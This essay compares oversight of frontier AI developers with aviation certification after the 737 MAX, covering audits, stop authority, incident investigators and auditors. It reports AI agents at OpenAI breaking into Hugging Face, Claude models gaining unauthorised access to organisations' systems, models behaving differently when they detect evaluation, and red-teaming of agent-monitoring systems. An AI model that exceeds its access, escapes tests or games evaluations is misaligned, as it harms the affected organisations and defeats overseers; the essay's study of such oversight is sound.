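Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on what happens after an audit than on its quality. They ask who inside an organisation can stop a system, who outside it can check the decision and what those outsiders can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They say that for most developers, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything.

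They want companies to answer these questions with a named person, a date, a number, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested. In particular, they value a count of the decisions that changed after someone objected. This would be more informative than a count of refusals, because a company where objections work early may rarely need to stop anything. It would also have exposed a weakness at Boeing, where engineers raised doubts about MCAS and the company made only minor changes. But a company could inflate the count by recording trivial objections, so an outsider would have to read a sample of them.

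The paper also proposes a supervisor with legal authority to stop a system, but only after companies have taken the easier step of publishing how they make decisions. This gradual approach is realistic because companies can start without a new law. Its weakness is that the first step depends on the companies' goodwill, and publishing who may stop a model does not make that person more likely to stop one.

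The industry's own guidance deals mostly with how assessors should behave. In September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would control their findings, and companies would get time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that managers skipped a safety check, because publishing it wouldn't help attackers.

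OpenAI has also published technical advice on evaluation. In it, OpenAI explains that a modern model's performance depends on its tools and environment, so a test that only asks questions and grades answers can be misleading. This advice is sound and strengthens the case for deep access, because an outsider who tests the model alone may miss what it can do with the company's internal software.

Legislators in California, where several of the leading developers are based, have so far had little success in requiring outside verification. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Another Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would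 in its original form have let the state authorise private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a reason to pay for certification, but also a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

### What aviation has and AI lacks

AI lacks the settled standards that aviation has. An FAA engineer can compare a latch with a required strength, and a software reviewer can ask for the tests that DO-178C prescribes, but AI assessors have no comparable rule for how often an agent may try to escape its test environment. Anthropic says there are also no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for outside testers, has published minimum conditions for their work, which Transluce will use to document its pilot. These conditions cover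 how an assessment is done, not whether the model passes.

Assessment can be useful even without a limit on risk. UL 4600 doesn't set one either, and an assessor can still find a flaw in a developer's argument. But without a limit, a company that receives a critical report can say that it weighed the risk differently, and nobody can show that it broke a rule.

Governments also mostly lack the power to refuse a model's release. An airliner can't enter service without the FAA's certificate, but no American federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The American government can use export controls against a model, and the European Commission can restrict one after its release. The power to block releases would not address all of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI, so a regulator that reviewed models only before release would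 have had no reason to look at them yet. An equivalent of the FAA would need some control over training and internal use, which would be far more intrusive than reviewing releases.

AI has only part of the accident investigation system that aviation has. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate accidents, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. California's act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it doesn't create an investigator like the NTSB. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

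*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues for an AI investigator modelled on the NTSB. One strong argument for this is that an investigator's published report can prompt every other company to look for the same fault. After OpenAI published its account of the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Published reports routinely prompt such searches in aviation, but Anthropic's search depended on OpenAI's decision to disclose.

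Courts may fill some of the gap. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Courts can force a company to hand over documents, but they also assign blame, so employees have less reason to be candid with them than with a safety investigator.

The last difference is speed. Boeing developed the MAX over several years, while AI companies release new models within months of each other. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on October 20 and November 5. Between the report and those reviews, METR also published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. A careful review can therefore arrive when the company is already working on something else. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long each system took to build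 and to check. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit finding and let it lapse when they no longer hold.

An assessor can run an exact copy of an AI model thousands of times in dangerous situations without putting a crew at risk, which is impossible with an airliner. This testing is less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' behaviour changed with their awareness of being evaluated. Records of what a model did in ordinary use are a useful check on this, but only the company can supply them.

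### Which 737 MAX lessons carry over

Of the lessons from certifying aircraft and cars, the need for a new review after a change applies best to AI developers. The closest equivalent in AI to the extension of MCAS is a change in what a model is allowed to do, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a company has assessed a coding agent whose work an engineer approves, and then lets the agent change the training software without approval. A mistake the engineer would have caught now reaches the next model. The company could easily count such changes and notify the assessor of each one, which would be much easier than a review after every small retraining.

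Protection for dissenting staff also carries over to AI developers, but the MAX record mainly supports giving staff a permitted way to take an unanswered question outside the company. Boeing's unit members needed that more than protection from dismissal. For an AI developer, that means a private line to the assessor as well as a rule against retaliation. Barkett and colleagues add that managers should have to answer safety objections in writing. That might have helped at Boeing, because somebody would have had to explain why a single sensor was acceptable.

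The case for expert overseers is good, but the MAX is not the best evidence for it, because the FAA lacked information about MCAS more than it lacked expertise. Barkett and colleagues believe that the gap between developers' expertise and outsiders' widens every year. METR's experience suggests that the gap does not yet prevent useful outside assessment. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so skilled outsiders with access can evidently find problems that insiders have missed, though monitoring software is easier to test than a claim about what a model will do next year.

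AI developers face much less outside control than Boeing did, because the FAA kept the power to refuse the certificate. Barkett and colleagues understate this difference when they describe the FAA's arrangement with Boeing as self-certification and say that AI developers now work the same way.

They also say that Boeing's culture overrode its engineers' concerns under commercial pressure. The emails about MCAS point more to honest technical mistakes, which sincere, safety-minded people at an AI company could also make. Their broader theory, that organisations come to accept a danger because nothing bad has happened yet, fits the Challenger disaster better than the MAX. NASA had seen the shuttle's rocket seals erode on earlier flights, while MCAS in its final form had no record of near misses in airline service. The case of the OpenAI engineers who noticed odd traffic in May is closer to Challenger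 than to the MAX.

The FAA itself missed the flaw in the MAX, so the case does not show that independence alone would have caught it. Boeing's overseers lacked both independence and access to information, and AI companies that advertise an assessor's independence while restricting what the assessor can see are offering the less useful of the two.

### Companies, governments and private auditors

The best argument for leaving assurance to the companies is that they find most of the problems. Anthropic found its four incidents through its own search. If each one appeared in a single transcript, an outsider who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. A company can search everything, knows which systems changed recently and can shut one down within minutes. But Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure, which weakens the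 argument. Outsiders can give company staff a reason to look for faults, which the staff are then good at finding.

Government assessors have no product to sell, can handle classified information about weapons, and could get legal powers to demand records. They are the natural choice for questions such as whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, where the best evidence is secret. But the FAA's trouble in keeping engineers would be worse in AI, where salaries are much higher. Governments also buy AI systems and want their own country's companies to succeed, so government assessors may face pressure from their superiors that private assessors do not. A government's legal powers stop at its borders, while a model is available almost everywhere.

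Private auditors can hire faster and pay more than governments, and they can compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An assessor who has seen four companies' safeguards can tell when one is unusually weak, which no company's own staff can do. Reuters reports that the negotiators have discussed barring assessors who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect trade secrets but lose some of this comparative knowledge. A milder rule could keep each assessor at one company but let their organisation compare conclusions across companies.

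Private auditors also have the least power to enforce their demands. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft if Boeing withholds a document. If Anthropic withholds one, METR can only say so and hope that customers, investors or legislators care. For now its influence depends on the company's fear of bad publicity, which will be weakest when competition is most intense. A government could strengthen private auditors without doing the technical work itself by giving them a legal right to records and requiring companies to answer their objections before giving a model new powers.
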